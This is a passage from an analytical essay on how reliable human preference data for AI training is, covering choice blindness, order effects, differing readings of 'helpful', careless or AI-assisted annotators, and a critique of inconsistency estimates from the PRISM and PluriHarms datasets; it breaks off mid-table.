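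Wu recruited 50 people online. Each compared 20 pairs of replies from a public dataset of chatbot conversations released by Anthropic. After ten of the choices, a new page showed only one of the two replies, without an A or B label, under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. In four of those ten cases, the page showed the reply the person had rejected.

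Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so by Wu's measure 91% went unnoticed. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants objected to none of their four swaps. One participant had chosen a reply explaining how the planet Venus came to be linked with the devil. The page then showed a different reply, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

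These results might suggest that participants had no preference to begin with, but the reasons they wrote point the other way. AI raters, with some manual checks, sorted the reasons by which reply they seemed to describe:

| What the reason described | Number | Share of swaps |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself, which the person pointed out | 18 | 9.0% |
| The reply the person had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
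| The reply on the page | 42 | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either reply | 71 | 35.5% |

More than a third of the reasons matched the original choice, even though the person was looking at the other reply. Someone with no reason for choosing a reply would have had little cause to describe it a moment later. Some of these matches may be due to chance, since two replies to the same question often share content. Wu could estimate how many by sorting the reasons for unswapped choices the same way and counting those that seemed to describe the reply not on the page.

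The 42 reasons that matched the swapped reply are better evidence of blindness, but they don't rule out a preference either. A person can prefer one reply and still see that the other has a clear list of steps. To notice the swap, participants also had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had chosen. Some pairs may have been very similar, because Wu excluded only nearly identical ones.

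Other participants may have noticed and said nothing. Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the person wrote that this was not the reply they had chosen, so criticism of the reply did not count. Nine people who never objected during the task described the manipulation afterwards. They may have assumed they had clicked the wrong button, or may not have wanted to delay a paid task.

Wu replies that silent awareness makes no difference in practice, because developers collect only the labels, and someone who notices a swap but doesn't object leaves the same wrong label. That would be true if annotation software swapped people's choices, but the software normally records the label when the person clicks, before any swap could happen. The experiment changed what people saw after they chose, so it doesn't measure how many recorded choices are wrong.

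Some evidence suggests that the participants' preferences were weak. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. A follow-up could show them the same pairs again later, side by side. If they had no preference, they would pick the reply they originally chose about half the time. The follow-up would also need pairs that had not been swapped, because the swap itself could have created a new preference. In earlier research on faces, a swap changed what people chose later.

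Wu's experiment casts doubt on using interviews to tell considered answers from guesses. People can give fluent, sincere reasons for a choice they did not make, so a good explanation is weak evidence that the reasons came before the choice.

### Separating order from preference

Position can also affect a choice without people realising it. Wu describes an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

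Developers can measure this influence by randomly varying which reply comes first. Suppose that 70% of annotators choose A when it comes first and 50% choose it when it comes second. The economists Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck set out a method in 2020 for learning from such data about "consistent choosers", the people who would choose the same option either way. It assumes that order pulls in only one direction, here towards the reply that comes first. Anyone who chooses A in second place would then also choose it in first place, which gives three groups:

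| Group | Choice when A is first | Choice when A is second | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose A | A | A | 50% |
| Always choose B | B | B | 30% |
| Follow the order | A | B | 20% |

Consistent choosers make up 80% of the annotators, and 62.5% of them (50 of every 80) choose A. A simple average of the two orders gives 60%, because it splits the order-followers' votes evenly between the replies. In the Bradley-Terry model, 62.5% corresponds to a difference in scores of 0.51 and 60% to a difference of 0.41. If the developer had always shown A first, the difference would have been 0.85, so varying the order removes most of the error by itself.

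The same method applies to Tversky and Kahneman's results if the wording shifted choices in only one direction. In that case, 22% of people would take the certain option under either wording, 28% would take the gamble under either, and 50% would switch with the wording. In the first version, 72% of people chose the certain option, but only 44% of those unaffected by the wording would choose it.

The annotators' choices can't confirm that order influences them in only one direction. Suppose instead that 30% of annotators choose whichever reply comes first and 10% choose whichever comes second, while 40% always choose A and 20% always choose B. A would again get 70% of the votes when shown first and 50% when shown second, but two-thirds of the annotators who always choose the same reply would choose A. The same votes would also result if 40% always chose A, 20% always chose B, 20% always chose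 the first reply and 20% tossed a coin.

To tell these cases apart, the developer could show the same people both orders. If order only favours the first reply, nobody should choose the reply shown second in both orders. In the other two examples, 10% and about 5% of annotators would do so. People's memory of the first comparison may affect their second choice, but this isn't a problem for an AI judge that starts afresh each time. Bansal and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, to compare about 42,000 pairs in both orders. Its choice changed with the order for 47.1% of the pairs, which they recorded as ties.

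Consistent choosers may also have stronger preferences than everyone else, since an annotator with a strong preference is more likely to ignore the order. The 62.5% may therefore describe only people with firm views. The other 20% might all slightly prefer A, all slightly prefer B, or have no preference. If they all have a preference, the share of all annotators who prefer A could be anywhere from 50 to 70%.

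## When annotators answer different questions

Varying the order of two replies works because everyone is answering the same question about them. It doesn't help if annotators understand the question differently or click without answering it. A careful annotator who misunderstands "helpful" and a bored one who clicks at random both produce measurement artifacts in Ghafouri and colleagues' scheme, but developers need different methods to detect each problem.

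### One word, two questions

A question has measurement invariance if people in the same position on the construct answer it in the same way, whatever group they belong to. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, review the methods for testing this. If θ is a person's position on the construct, g is their group and r is their answer, invariance means that:

P(r | θ, g) = P(r | θ)

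In other words, for anyone who already knows θ, the person's group adds nothing to the prediction.

Suppose two groups of annotators compare the replies to the user who is panicking about a presentation. In both groups, the calm reply has a Bradley-Terry score 1 higher than the reply with a dozen facts, so 73% of each group would choose the calm reply for themselves. But the developer asks which reply is more "helpful". One group takes this to mean "informative", on which the reply with the facts scores 2 higher, and the other takes it to mean "supportive", on which the calm reply scores 2 higher.

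| Share choosing the calm reply | Group that reads "helpful" as "informative" | Group that reads "helpful" as "supportive" |
|---|---|---|
| Which reply would you rather get? | 73% | 73% |
| Which reply is more helpful? | 12% | 88% |

A developer who asked only about helpfulness would think the groups had sharply conflicting values, even though they want the same thing. If the groups were equally large, pooling their votes would give a tie. A personalized system would do worse for the annotators who read "helpful" as "informative", because it would send them the list of facts, which 73% of them don't want.

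A gap between groups doesn't prove that invariance has failed, because the groups may want different things. High reliability within each group doesn't distinguish these explanations either. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compares an AI judge with two human panels that rated the same items. The panels' average ratings had reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.83, yet the judge appeared strongly valid against one panel and uncorrelated with the other. The paper covers a single dataset and doesn't identify the cause, but every candidate cause it gives concerns how the ratings were commissioned.

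### Testing for a different reading

Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis tests invariance one item at a time, by comparing people from different groups who are in the same position on the construct. For a choice between a calm reply and a factual one, a simple version is:

P(calm) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = a·θ + d + δ

Here θ is how much the annotator favours warmth over information, a is how strongly the item depends on θ, and d is the calm reply's general appeal. The last term, δ, is zero for one group and measures any additional effect of belonging to the other. If δ is not zero for the second group, the item works differently in the two groups.

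Nobody can observe θ, so analysts have to estimate it from other items, which may have the same fault. In an example from Wallin and Huang, the values of δ on five items are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. If an analyst wrongly trusts the fifth item and sets its δ to zero, the values become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, and the group's average θ rises by 0.8. The three sound items now look faulty and the worst item looks sound, but the model predicts exactly the same answers.

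DIF analysis therefore needs anchors, items the analyst has good reason to trust. Without anchors, the analyst can assume that most items are sound and choose the solution with the smallest total of differences. This works in the example because three of the five items are sound.

DIF analysis can find a faulty question among sound ones, but it would miss differing readings of "helpful" if the word appeared in every question. Annotators who read it as "supportive" would lean towards the warmer reply in every pair, and lean furthest where the replies differed most in warmth. Annotators who simply valued support more would do the same, so the analysis would attribute the whole shift to θ and report no faulty items. To detect the problem, the developer would need to ask about some of the pairs without using the word, for example "Which reply would you rather get?"

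The developer also has to know which groups to compare. Annotators who read a question the same way may not share an age, a nationality or any other recorded characteristic. Statistical models can sort people into groups by their answers alone, but Wallin and Huang warn that such groups may differ only in θ, so finding them doesn't show that anyone read the question differently.

People also use the same scale differently, and anchoring vignettes are meant to correct for this. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported having more say, although Mexicans had recently voted their ruling party out of office. The respondents also rated five fictional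 people on the same scale. One of these, Moses, had no clean drinking water, could not vote and suffered in silence. When the researchers placed each respondent relative to the fictional people, the ranking of the two countries reversed, and 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated their own say below that of Moses.

A developer could do the same by having all annotators rate two reference replies, one poor and one good. If y is the rating of a new reply, and z₁ and z₂ are the same annotator's ratings of the poor and good references, the corrected rating is:

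(y − z₁) / (z₂ − z₁)

An annotator who gives the references 20 and 60 and the new reply 50 has placed it three-quarters of the way from the lower reference to the higher one. Another who gives the references 60 and 90 and the new reply 70 has placed it only a third of the way up, so the second annotator thinks less of the reply despite giving it a higher score.

The correction works only if annotators use the scale the same way for the references as for everything else and agree, apart from random error, on how good the references are. It can therefore adjust for annotators who mean different things by "70", but not for those who read "helpful" differently. If the calm reply and the dozen facts were the references, the two groups would rank them in opposite orders. The developer would then know that something was wrong, but not whether the groups differed in how they read "helpful" or in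 what they valued.

The most direct method is the cognitive interview, in which an interviewer asks people to put a question into their own words or to think aloud as they answer. Wu's experiment with swapped choices showed that people can sincerely explain choices they never made, but this is less of a concern here because annotators can say what "helpful" means to them before they see any replies. Interviews take time, and a few of them won't show how a thousand other annotators interpret the word. The developer could use them to learn the different interpretations, then ask all the annotators to pick the one closest to their own.

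### Liberals, conservatives and unfamiliar words

Survey questions about ideology are a well-documented example of questions that work differently in different groups. Up to half of Black Americans call themselves conservative in national surveys, but most support the Democratic Party. Many scholars attributed this to racial solidarity, arguing that these voters hold conservative views but stay with the party they associate with racial progress. *The Curious Case of Black "Conservatives"* (Jefferson, 2024) argues instead that many Black respondents are unfamiliar with the words "liberal" and "conservative" and misapply them.

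CDDRL's *'Black Conservatism' and Familiarity with Ideological Concepts*, a Stanford research centre's summary of the study, reports that the correlation between party and ideology in 2016 was 0.73 among White Americans and 0.001 among Black Americans. In 2012, 30% of Black respondents rated Barack Obama as conservative and 29% rated his Republican opponent, Mitt Romney, as liberal. When asked about their own ideology, 41% of Black respondents and 19% of White respondents said "don't know".

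Jefferson then built a five-item scale of familiarity, based on whether people correctly placed the parties and their presidential candidates. Black respondents who scored higher were less likely to call themselves conservative, and those who did were more likely to be Republicans. These results held after Jefferson controlled for religiosity and the interviewer's race.

This is good evidence that the same scale means less to one group than to another, but it is less clear why party and label agree among people who know the words. A Democrat who has learned that Democrats are called liberals may adopt the label out of loyalty, without considering what liberals believe. Yeung and Quek (2024), in *Self-reported political ideology*, tested the effect of the labels in a survey of 3,828 Americans. One randomly chosen group answered the usual question. Another group placed themselves between textbook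 definitions of the two positions, written without the words "liberal" and "conservative". Without the labels, the correlation between party and ideology fell from 0.58 to 0.26, and the middle position became the most common answer among both Democrats and Republicans.

So the labels misled both people who didn't know them and people who knew them mainly as names for their own side and the opposing side. A developer who worries that "helpful" or "harmless" might also mislead annotators could run the same experiment, giving some annotators the usual word and others a description of the quality that doesn't use the word.

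Jefferson's case also shows how hard it can be to give an answer a single label. A Democrat who picks "conservative" without knowing the word has no view on the question as worded, which suggests a non-attitude. But the same person may have firm views on taxes and policing that a better question would have measured, which suggests an artifact. A researcher could reasonably discard the answer, but could not reasonably conclude from it that the person has no political opinions.

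### Why annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for the causes of annotator disagreement in two datasets of AI replies. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of replies. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each reply's overall helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which reply was better, unless all the judgments were ties or slight preferences. About 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

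The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted them by ten possible causes of disagreement. The most common were:

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
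| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |

A pair could have several causes of disagreement, so the percentages for the ten causes add up to about 160% in each dataset. In one pair, the user had told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. The model described itself as a server in one reply and imitated the server's command prompt in the other. Annotators who preferred different replies may have had the same standards and disagreed only about what the user wanted.

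Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from annotators' errors. Their coding can't fully support this, because it has no category for annotators who hadn't read the replies or had no preference. The coders worked only from the text and didn't ask annotators for their reasons. If one reply was much longer than the other, the coders could attribute a disagreement to length even if both annotators had guessed. They could test for this by also coding pairs on which annotators agreed. If those pairs differed in length just as often, length would explain much less of the disagreement. The coders' agreement with each other was moderate, at 0.59 and 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

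Even a correct code leaves the developer with a choice. An annotator who marks down a 350-word reply may dislike long replies, or may think that this user needed a quick answer. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) argues that dataset builders should decide in advance whether they want annotators' own views. Descriptive instructions ask for those views, so that the data can show the range of beliefs, while prescriptive instructions ask annotators to apply one stated belief consistently. The paper illustrates the contrast with an experiment on labelling hate speech.

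The instruction "Choose the reply you would rather get" is descriptive, while "Choose the reply that gives the user a step they can take tonight, and ignore length" is prescriptive. If two careful annotators disagree under the prescriptive instruction, the rule is probably unclear and the developer should rewrite it. Annotators following a prescriptive instruction may also have to vote against their own taste, so the developer no longer wants what the classification calls a "genuine preference" from them. "Choose the more helpful reply" could be either kind, and annotators have to guess which.

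### When the reading and the value both differ

The two explanations for a gap between groups can both be true. Zheng (2026), in *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales*, studies four questions about the qualities people want in children, which political scientists use to measure authoritarianism. Black Americans score higher than White Americans on this measure but hold more egalitarian policy views. One reason may be that valuing "respect for elders" expresses a family norm for some people and a belief in hierarchy for others. Parents may also value obedience because they think it keeps a child safe in a hostile environment.

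Zheng chose as anchors the items that seemed to work alike in both groups and allowed the others to differ. This reduced the gap without removing it, which suggests that Black and White respondents differed both in how they answered the questions and in the trait itself. The size of each difference depends on the anchors, and with only four items, one bad anchor could change the result a lot.

The same mixture could occur in judgments of AI replies. Suppose a user asks whether to take a job abroad against their parents' wishes, and one reply encourages independence while the other stresses the family. When asked which reply is more helpful, 73% of one group and 27% of another choose the one that encourages independence. When asked which reply they would rather a friend received, 62% and 38% choose it. In Bradley-Terry scores, the gap between the groups is 2 on the first question and 1 on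 the second. Half the disagreement about helpfulness would then come from how the groups interpret the word "helpful", and half from a difference in values.

This calculation depends on the question about a friend being neutral, which it may not be. People who put family first may think that helping someone includes keeping their family together, so their values would determine what they mean by "help". King and colleagues concede that if a concept means something entirely different in another culture, no procedure, including their own, will produce comparable measures. The developer would have to choose a definition of help, and groups that define it differently could reasonably object to that choice.

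### Annotators who don't do the task

In the cases above, people answered a question carefully, even if it wasn't the developer's, but other annotators barely read the question. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of people labelling quotations with and without AI suggestions, reports that annotators failed 11.6% of comprehension checks. Because people who guess pass some checks by luck, about 15% of the answers to these checks would have been guesses if each check had four options and guessing caused all the failures. But attentive annotators can also fail a check because it is hard, so the true share of guesses may be lower.

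A typical attention check tells the annotator to select a particular answer. Like a catch item, it quickly exposes people who never read, but it often misses people whose attention comes and goes. An annotator who guesses on one item in five will pass a four-option check 85% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25) and will pass three in a row 61% of the time.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention can't fully explain the inconsistencies they found, because annotators who passed attention checks were inconsistent too. Given these odds, that is weak evidence. They also observed that the same annotators judged unambiguous items consistently, which is much stronger evidence because lapses of attention should affect easy items too.

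Developers also check annotators against an expert's answers, but this penalizes people who answer carefully and disagree with the expert. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose checking annotators against their own earlier answers instead. In their model, an annotator either considers an item carefully or picks one of the two responses at random. If a careful annotator would agree with the expert on 70% of pairs, one who is careful only 80% of the time would agree on 66%, a difference that takes a great many pairs to detect. If careful annotators always repeated their choices, the less careful one would repeat only 82% of theirs, which is far easier to detect.

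Retesting annotators for self-consistency is an imperfect check on their care, because attentive annotators can waver over close calls and careless ones may always pick the longer reply. The check works better on pairs with a clear winner, and in some of those pairs the better reply should be the shorter one.

An annotator who misreads the scale, taking 0 to mean "most harmful" when it means "harmless", will give repeatable but reversed ratings. On obvious cases, these ratings have a strong negative correlation with other people's, while careless ratings have almost no correlation with them. The developer can correct reversed ratings by subtracting each from 100, but has no way to recover ratings from random clicks.

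Fatigue should make annotators fail more checks as a session goes on. Liu and colleagues name exhaustion as a cause of poor annotation but don't estimate how common it is. A developer could estimate this by comparing early failures with late ones, which requires placing checks throughout the session and not only at the start.

### Answers from AI tools

Some annotators now pass the work to a chatbot. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recruited 250 people in mid-2025 for a survey about drones and privacy and recorded their typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs. They estimated that under 10% of participants on the study-recruitment platform Prolific used AI to help with a written answer, compared with over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. These figures include people who used AI only to correct their grammar, and the researchers could not confirm who had used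 it. They also found that blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the quality of the answers.

Researchers may overlook many AI-generated answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers said they had noticed AI-generated ones. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% said so, which suggests that less experienced researchers miss some.

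Attention checks offer little protection against AI answers. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) reports that an AI agent built to take surveys passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. Screening can even increase the share of AI answers. Suppose that 80% of annotators are attentive people who pass each check 98% of the time, 10% click at random among four options, and 10% use an AI that passes 99.8% of the time. After three checks, almost all the random clickers are gone, and AI users make up nearly 12% of the remaining annotators.

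Westwood's experiment shows what an agent can do but doesn't measure how many people use one. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood overstates the case and conflates separate risks. One of them works for Prolific, and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found little sign of chatbots in survey data so far. Two Prolific employees co-wrote the study, though an outside researcher called the work rigorous. Xu and Malkin found no participants using agents that operate a browser, but they collected their data before such agents were widely available.

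People may still be a larger problem than bots. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the psychologist Leib Litman describes an industry of people who take surveys for money, some using worker accounts they have bought. Many apparent bots turned out to be people abroad who spoke little English. Annotators who speak little English might judge two English replies by their length or layout, which would add a consistent bias instead of random noise.

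Most of this evidence comes from surveys with written answers. Chatbot use is harder to detect when annotators compare AI replies, because they leave only a click and no text to examine. A chatbot's choices would also tend to pass a retest, so the consistency tests could classify them as a person's genuine preferences. If several annotators used the same chatbot, their agreement would rise and the data would look better. Developers can still record whether annotators copy the replies or leave the page before choosing, as Xu and Malkin did with their survey, but this would miss someone who photographs the screen with a phone.

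## What two feedback datasets show

Researchers can't use most feedback datasets for a proper retest, because no one was asked the same thing twice. Ghafouri and colleagues instead looked for accidental repeats in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. They found people who had given very different scores to what looked like the same content, and take this as evidence that non-attitudes and constructed preferences occur in real AI feedback. The strength of that evidence depends on what people saw when they gave their scores.

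### How people gave the scores

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains conversations that 1,500 people had with 21 language models in late 2023. The researchers asked each person to hold six conversations: two on anything they liked, two on something that mattered to them and two on something controversial. After sending an opening message, participants saw replies from up to four models and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider positions as scores from 1 to 100 but never showed participants the numbers.

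The highest-scoring model continued the conversation, giving two replies to each later message, and the participant rated both. The dataset contains 68,371 rated replies from 8,011 conversations. Kirk and colleagues chose sliders so that people could show how strongly they preferred a reply, but they acknowledge that a more demanding scale adds noise to each person's scores.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings of requests rather than replies. In the study, 100 people in the United States rated the same 150 requests, in random order, from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximally harmful). They imagined that an AI assistant had answered each request helpfully and accurately. The scale came with an example for each end, a question about the weather in Seattle at 0 and one about trafficking children at 100, and participants used their own values to rate requests in between. The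 researchers excluded eight other people who failed an attention check.

The language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote the PluriHarms requests by turning each of 5,692 existing prompts into 11 versions, rising in steps from harmless to plainly harmful. Li and colleagues then selected 150 of these versions, with at most two from any one prompt. They chose mostly from the middle of the range, where they expected people to disagree. So if two requests look alike, they may well be versions that the model wrote to differ in harm.

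### Identical replies, different scores

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of ratings in which one person had scored very similar content twice. In 136 of these pairs (19.9%), the scores were at least 15 points apart, with an average gap of 34 points. The researchers kept only the 44 of these 136 pairs that had the same prompt, reply and model. In 71 of the 92 pairs they dropped, the two texts weren't identical, so the person may have liked one better.

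They sorted the 44 exact repeats into the four kinds of answer. The counts below also show what sort of message the chatbot was replying to:

| Type of message | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artifact | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, such as a greeting | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matter of opinion or taste | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Value-laden | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
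| Request for a piece of work | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

The non-attitudes include the reply to "Hello" that one annotator scored 10, 50 and 100, and a correct explanation of whether people may bury a geocache (a container hidden for an outdoor treasure hunt) that another annotator scored 89 and 15. The constructed preferences include a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one person scored 87 and 54. The only genuine but unsettled preference concerned a chatbot's reply agreeing with a user's remark about people who lead insurrections. The annotator scored that reply 63 and 85.

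The 44 cases are pairs of ratings, so a few people can account for many of them. For example, scores of 10, 50 and 100 make three pairs, and the scores in each pair differ by more than 15 points. The annotator who rated the greeting therefore probably accounts for three of the 25 non-attitudes.

The strong link between type of message and kind of answer partly results from how Ghafouri and colleagues classified the answers. Message type was one of the five features they coded to decide between the kinds, and their typical profile for a non-attitude begins with generic or factual content. They describe this profile as a guide, not a fixed rule, and regard the link as evidence that their classification captures meaningful distinctions. But even as a guide, the profile would produce a table much like this one if greetings and political questions gave unstable scores for the same reason.

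The scores barely separate the two main kinds, with an average gap of 36.5 points for non-attitudes and 33.1 for constructed preferences. A fairer test would use evidence that the coders hadn't already relied on, such as whether annotators choose "cannot judge" for greetings but not for questions about Kanye West.

The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of the unstable repeats, not 57% of PRISM. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are, because they examined only repeats with large gaps between scores. In 80% of the wider set of 683 pairs, the two scores were within 15 points of each other, compared with the 28% expected from random scores.

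The 15-point threshold should also be interpreted cautiously. It was chosen partly because it exceeds roughly one standard deviation of the changes in annotators' scores. But if changes follow a bell curve, about a third of them will exceed one standard deviation, even if all the changes are small. Participants also never saw a number, so a 15-point change meant moving an unmarked slider by about a seventh of its length.

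### What else was on the screen

A retest should separate the two ratings in time, but some of the 44 repeats probably didn't. After the opening message, PRISM showed two replies from the same model to each message. The models had instructions to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, so the two replies would sometimes have been identical.

One of the constructed preferences looks like such a case. An annotator who had been discussing slavery with the chatbot asked whether it wanted to change the topic. It said yes in a reply several sentences long that mentioned the discussion, and the annotator scored one copy of this reply 90 and the other 59. If the ratings came from different occasions, the annotator would have had to ask the same question in two conversations and get the same long reply both times. It's much more likely that both copies were on the screen together.

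If so, the case is an accidental catch item, though the scores are still odd. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that different considerations stood out on each occasion, so the reply first seemed tactful and later evasive, but that is harder to believe if the person rated both copies within a minute. The person may not have read the second copy, or may have assumed that the two replies must differ and that they were supposed to pick a winner. Anyone with the dataset could check which message each rating belongs to.

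The three ratings of the greeting can't all come from one such screen, because a model never gave more than two replies to a message. But each time, the greeting probably appeared next to other replies, which could easily have moved its score. An annotator who finds a greeting adequate might give it 100 next to three clumsy ones but 50 next to a warmer one. PRISM also gave people a reason to exaggerate small differences, since the top score decided which model they would talk to next. Someone who saw four adequate greetings might put one slider at the top and the others near the bottom just to make the choice.

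The researchers could check whether the annotator really was inconsistent by comparing the greeting's score with the scores of the other replies on each screen. If the greeting beat the other replies each time, its three scores agree on everything a Bradley-Terry model would use. If it won once and lost twice against nearly the same replies, the annotator was inconsistent.

### Why another count gives 55%

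In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues report a much higher rate for PRISM. With the same similarity threshold, they count 43,933 similar pairs, of which 24,138 (54.9%) have scores at least 15 points apart. They present this as a check on the main result, and the rate hardly changes with a looser or stricter threshold.

The size of this pool suggests that it consists of pairs of replies to the same opening message. PRISM has 27,172 messages from users, of which 8,011 opened a conversation and 19,161 came later. If each later message received two replies, that accounts for 38,322 of the 68,371 rated replies and leaves about 30,000 replies to opening messages, or 3.75 per conversation. Pairing the replies to each opening message would then give about 42,000 pairs, close to the appendix's figure.

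So most of the pool probably consists of different models' answers to the same message. The researchers counted these answers as similar because the message was identical, but PRISM asked people to score them against each other. A 15-point gap would then usually mean that the person liked one answer better than another.

The rate stays at 54 to 55% even when the required similarity is perfect, which fits the explanation that only the user's messages had to match. If raising the threshold had also selected more similar answers, people should have given them more similar scores.

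The 20% and the 55% therefore measure different things, and the 55% doesn't show that more than half of PRISM's ratings are unreliable.

### Seven pairs of requests

No annotator in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each annotator's ratings of requests with similar meanings. They found seven pairs of such requests, which gave 673 pairs of ratings. The two scores were at least 15 points apart in 240 of these (35.7%), and 91 of the 100 annotators had at least one such gap. The second figure adds little to the first, because about 95% of people would have at least one gap across seven pairs if gaps occurred independently at a 36% rate.

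The researchers judged that three of the seven pairs asked for the same thing and that the other four differed in substance. For each of those four, they decided which request was worse. They counted an answer as inconsistent if someone scored two equivalent requests more than 30 points apart, or scored the worse of two different requests more than 15 points below the other.

| Pair | Average score, first request | Average score, second request | Inconsistent answers |
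|---|---|---|---|
| *Equivalent* | | | |
| Education of a bank's executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
| *Different in substance* | | | |
| Gaining the trust of children under 12, or aged 14 to 16 | 85.9 | 79.5 | 3.0% |
| A school's grade records, or pupils' personal details | 28.4 | 51.1 | 7.4% |
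| Cruelty to a cat, mild or graphic | 68.2 | 74.2 | 10.0% |
| Self-injury, with or without a stated wish to avoid it | 63.1 | 68.4 | 11.2% |

Overall, 16.7% of the answers on equivalent pairs were inconsistent, as were 7.9% of those on the other pairs. These figures are far more informative than the 35.7%. In 106 (44%) of the 240 large gaps that the first count treated as inconsistencies, the annotator had scored the worse request higher, as the researchers thought a sensible person should.

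It is also doubtful that the equivalent pairs are really equivalent. The annotator who gave the two reactor requests 100 and 0 was an extreme case, but the group as a whole also scored the first higher, by 15 points on average. The first request mentions ignoring alarms, and the second mentions maximizing power output. People may have reacted to the wording alone, or thought the second user was more likely to be interested in engineering than in causing an accident. If the two requests are versions of one original, Li and colleagues will have recorded DeepSeek-V3's intended harm level for each, and a difference between those levels would be evidence that the pair is not equivalent.

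By contrast, the averages for the pair about apps are only a point apart, yet more than a fifth of people scored the two requests over 30 points apart. If one wording had simply sounded worse, its average should have been higher. Each wording may have alarmed different people, or people might have changed their scores just as much if they had read the same wording twice.

Ordinary variation could produce gaps of this size. Suppose a person's score for any request varies between occasions with a standard deviation of 15 points. The difference between two such scores then has a standard deviation of about 21 points. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 16% of them will exceed 30 points even if the wording has no effect. That is almost exactly the rate on the equivalent pairs. Isolating framing sensitivity would require showing some people the same wording twice and others both wordings,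 then comparing the gaps.

For the other four pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues treat a score in the wrong direction as a sign of a non-attitude. Their best example is an annotator who gave 100 to the milder request about the cat and 6 to the graphic one. They argue that no coherent set of values could produce these scores, though they allow that the person may have confused the ends of the scale, which would make the scores a measurement artifact.

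In the pair about self-injury, one annotator gave 45 to the user who claimed to want to avoid the risks and 0 to the user who gave no reason. That could be a non-attitude too, or the annotator may have suspected a cover story. A single researcher decided which request in each pair was worse, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that independent judges would make the result more convincing.

"When Human Feedback Is Not a Preference" also reports a small survey in which 15 people rated two pairs of reworded requests from PluriHarms and 15 items in the style of PRISM. The mean score shifted by 17.7 points between wordings, averaged over the two pairs, but only one pair showed a statistically significant effect. Two of the 15 participants (about 13%) changed a score by 15 points or more.

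These results are hard to reconcile. With just two pairs, an average of 17.7 and the reported standard deviation of 11.5 mean that one pair shifted by about 26 points or more. But if 13 of the 15 people moved by less than 15 points, the average could barely reach 26 even if everyone moved in the same direction, those 13 by nearly 15 points and the other two by the full length of the scale. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the survey adds little to the evidence from PluriHarms.

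### The inconsistency ratio

Seven pairs are too few to show which annotators are unreliable, so Ghafouri and colleagues devised a measure that doesn't need repeats. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and the researchers kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each annotator and each theme with at least five rated requests, they calculated:

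inconsistency ratio = V(theme) / V(random)

V(theme) is the variance of an annotator's scores within a theme. V(random) is the average variance of the annotator's scores in random sets of the same size, drawn from all the requests they rated. The researchers read a V(theme)/V(random) ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences, a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones, and a ratio well above 1 as a sign of pronounced instability. Most annotators' ratios averaged below 1.

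V(theme) compares scores for different requests, even ones that an annotator should score very differently. For example, one request about privacy might ask how schools store grades, and another might ask for help stalking someone. In a hypothetical case, two annotators each rate five requests about privacy, from harmless to appalling, and five on various other subjects, so only privacy has enough requests to count as a theme.

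| | Scores on privacy | Other scores | V(theme) | V(random) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the cases apart | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 1,000 | 889 | 1.13 |
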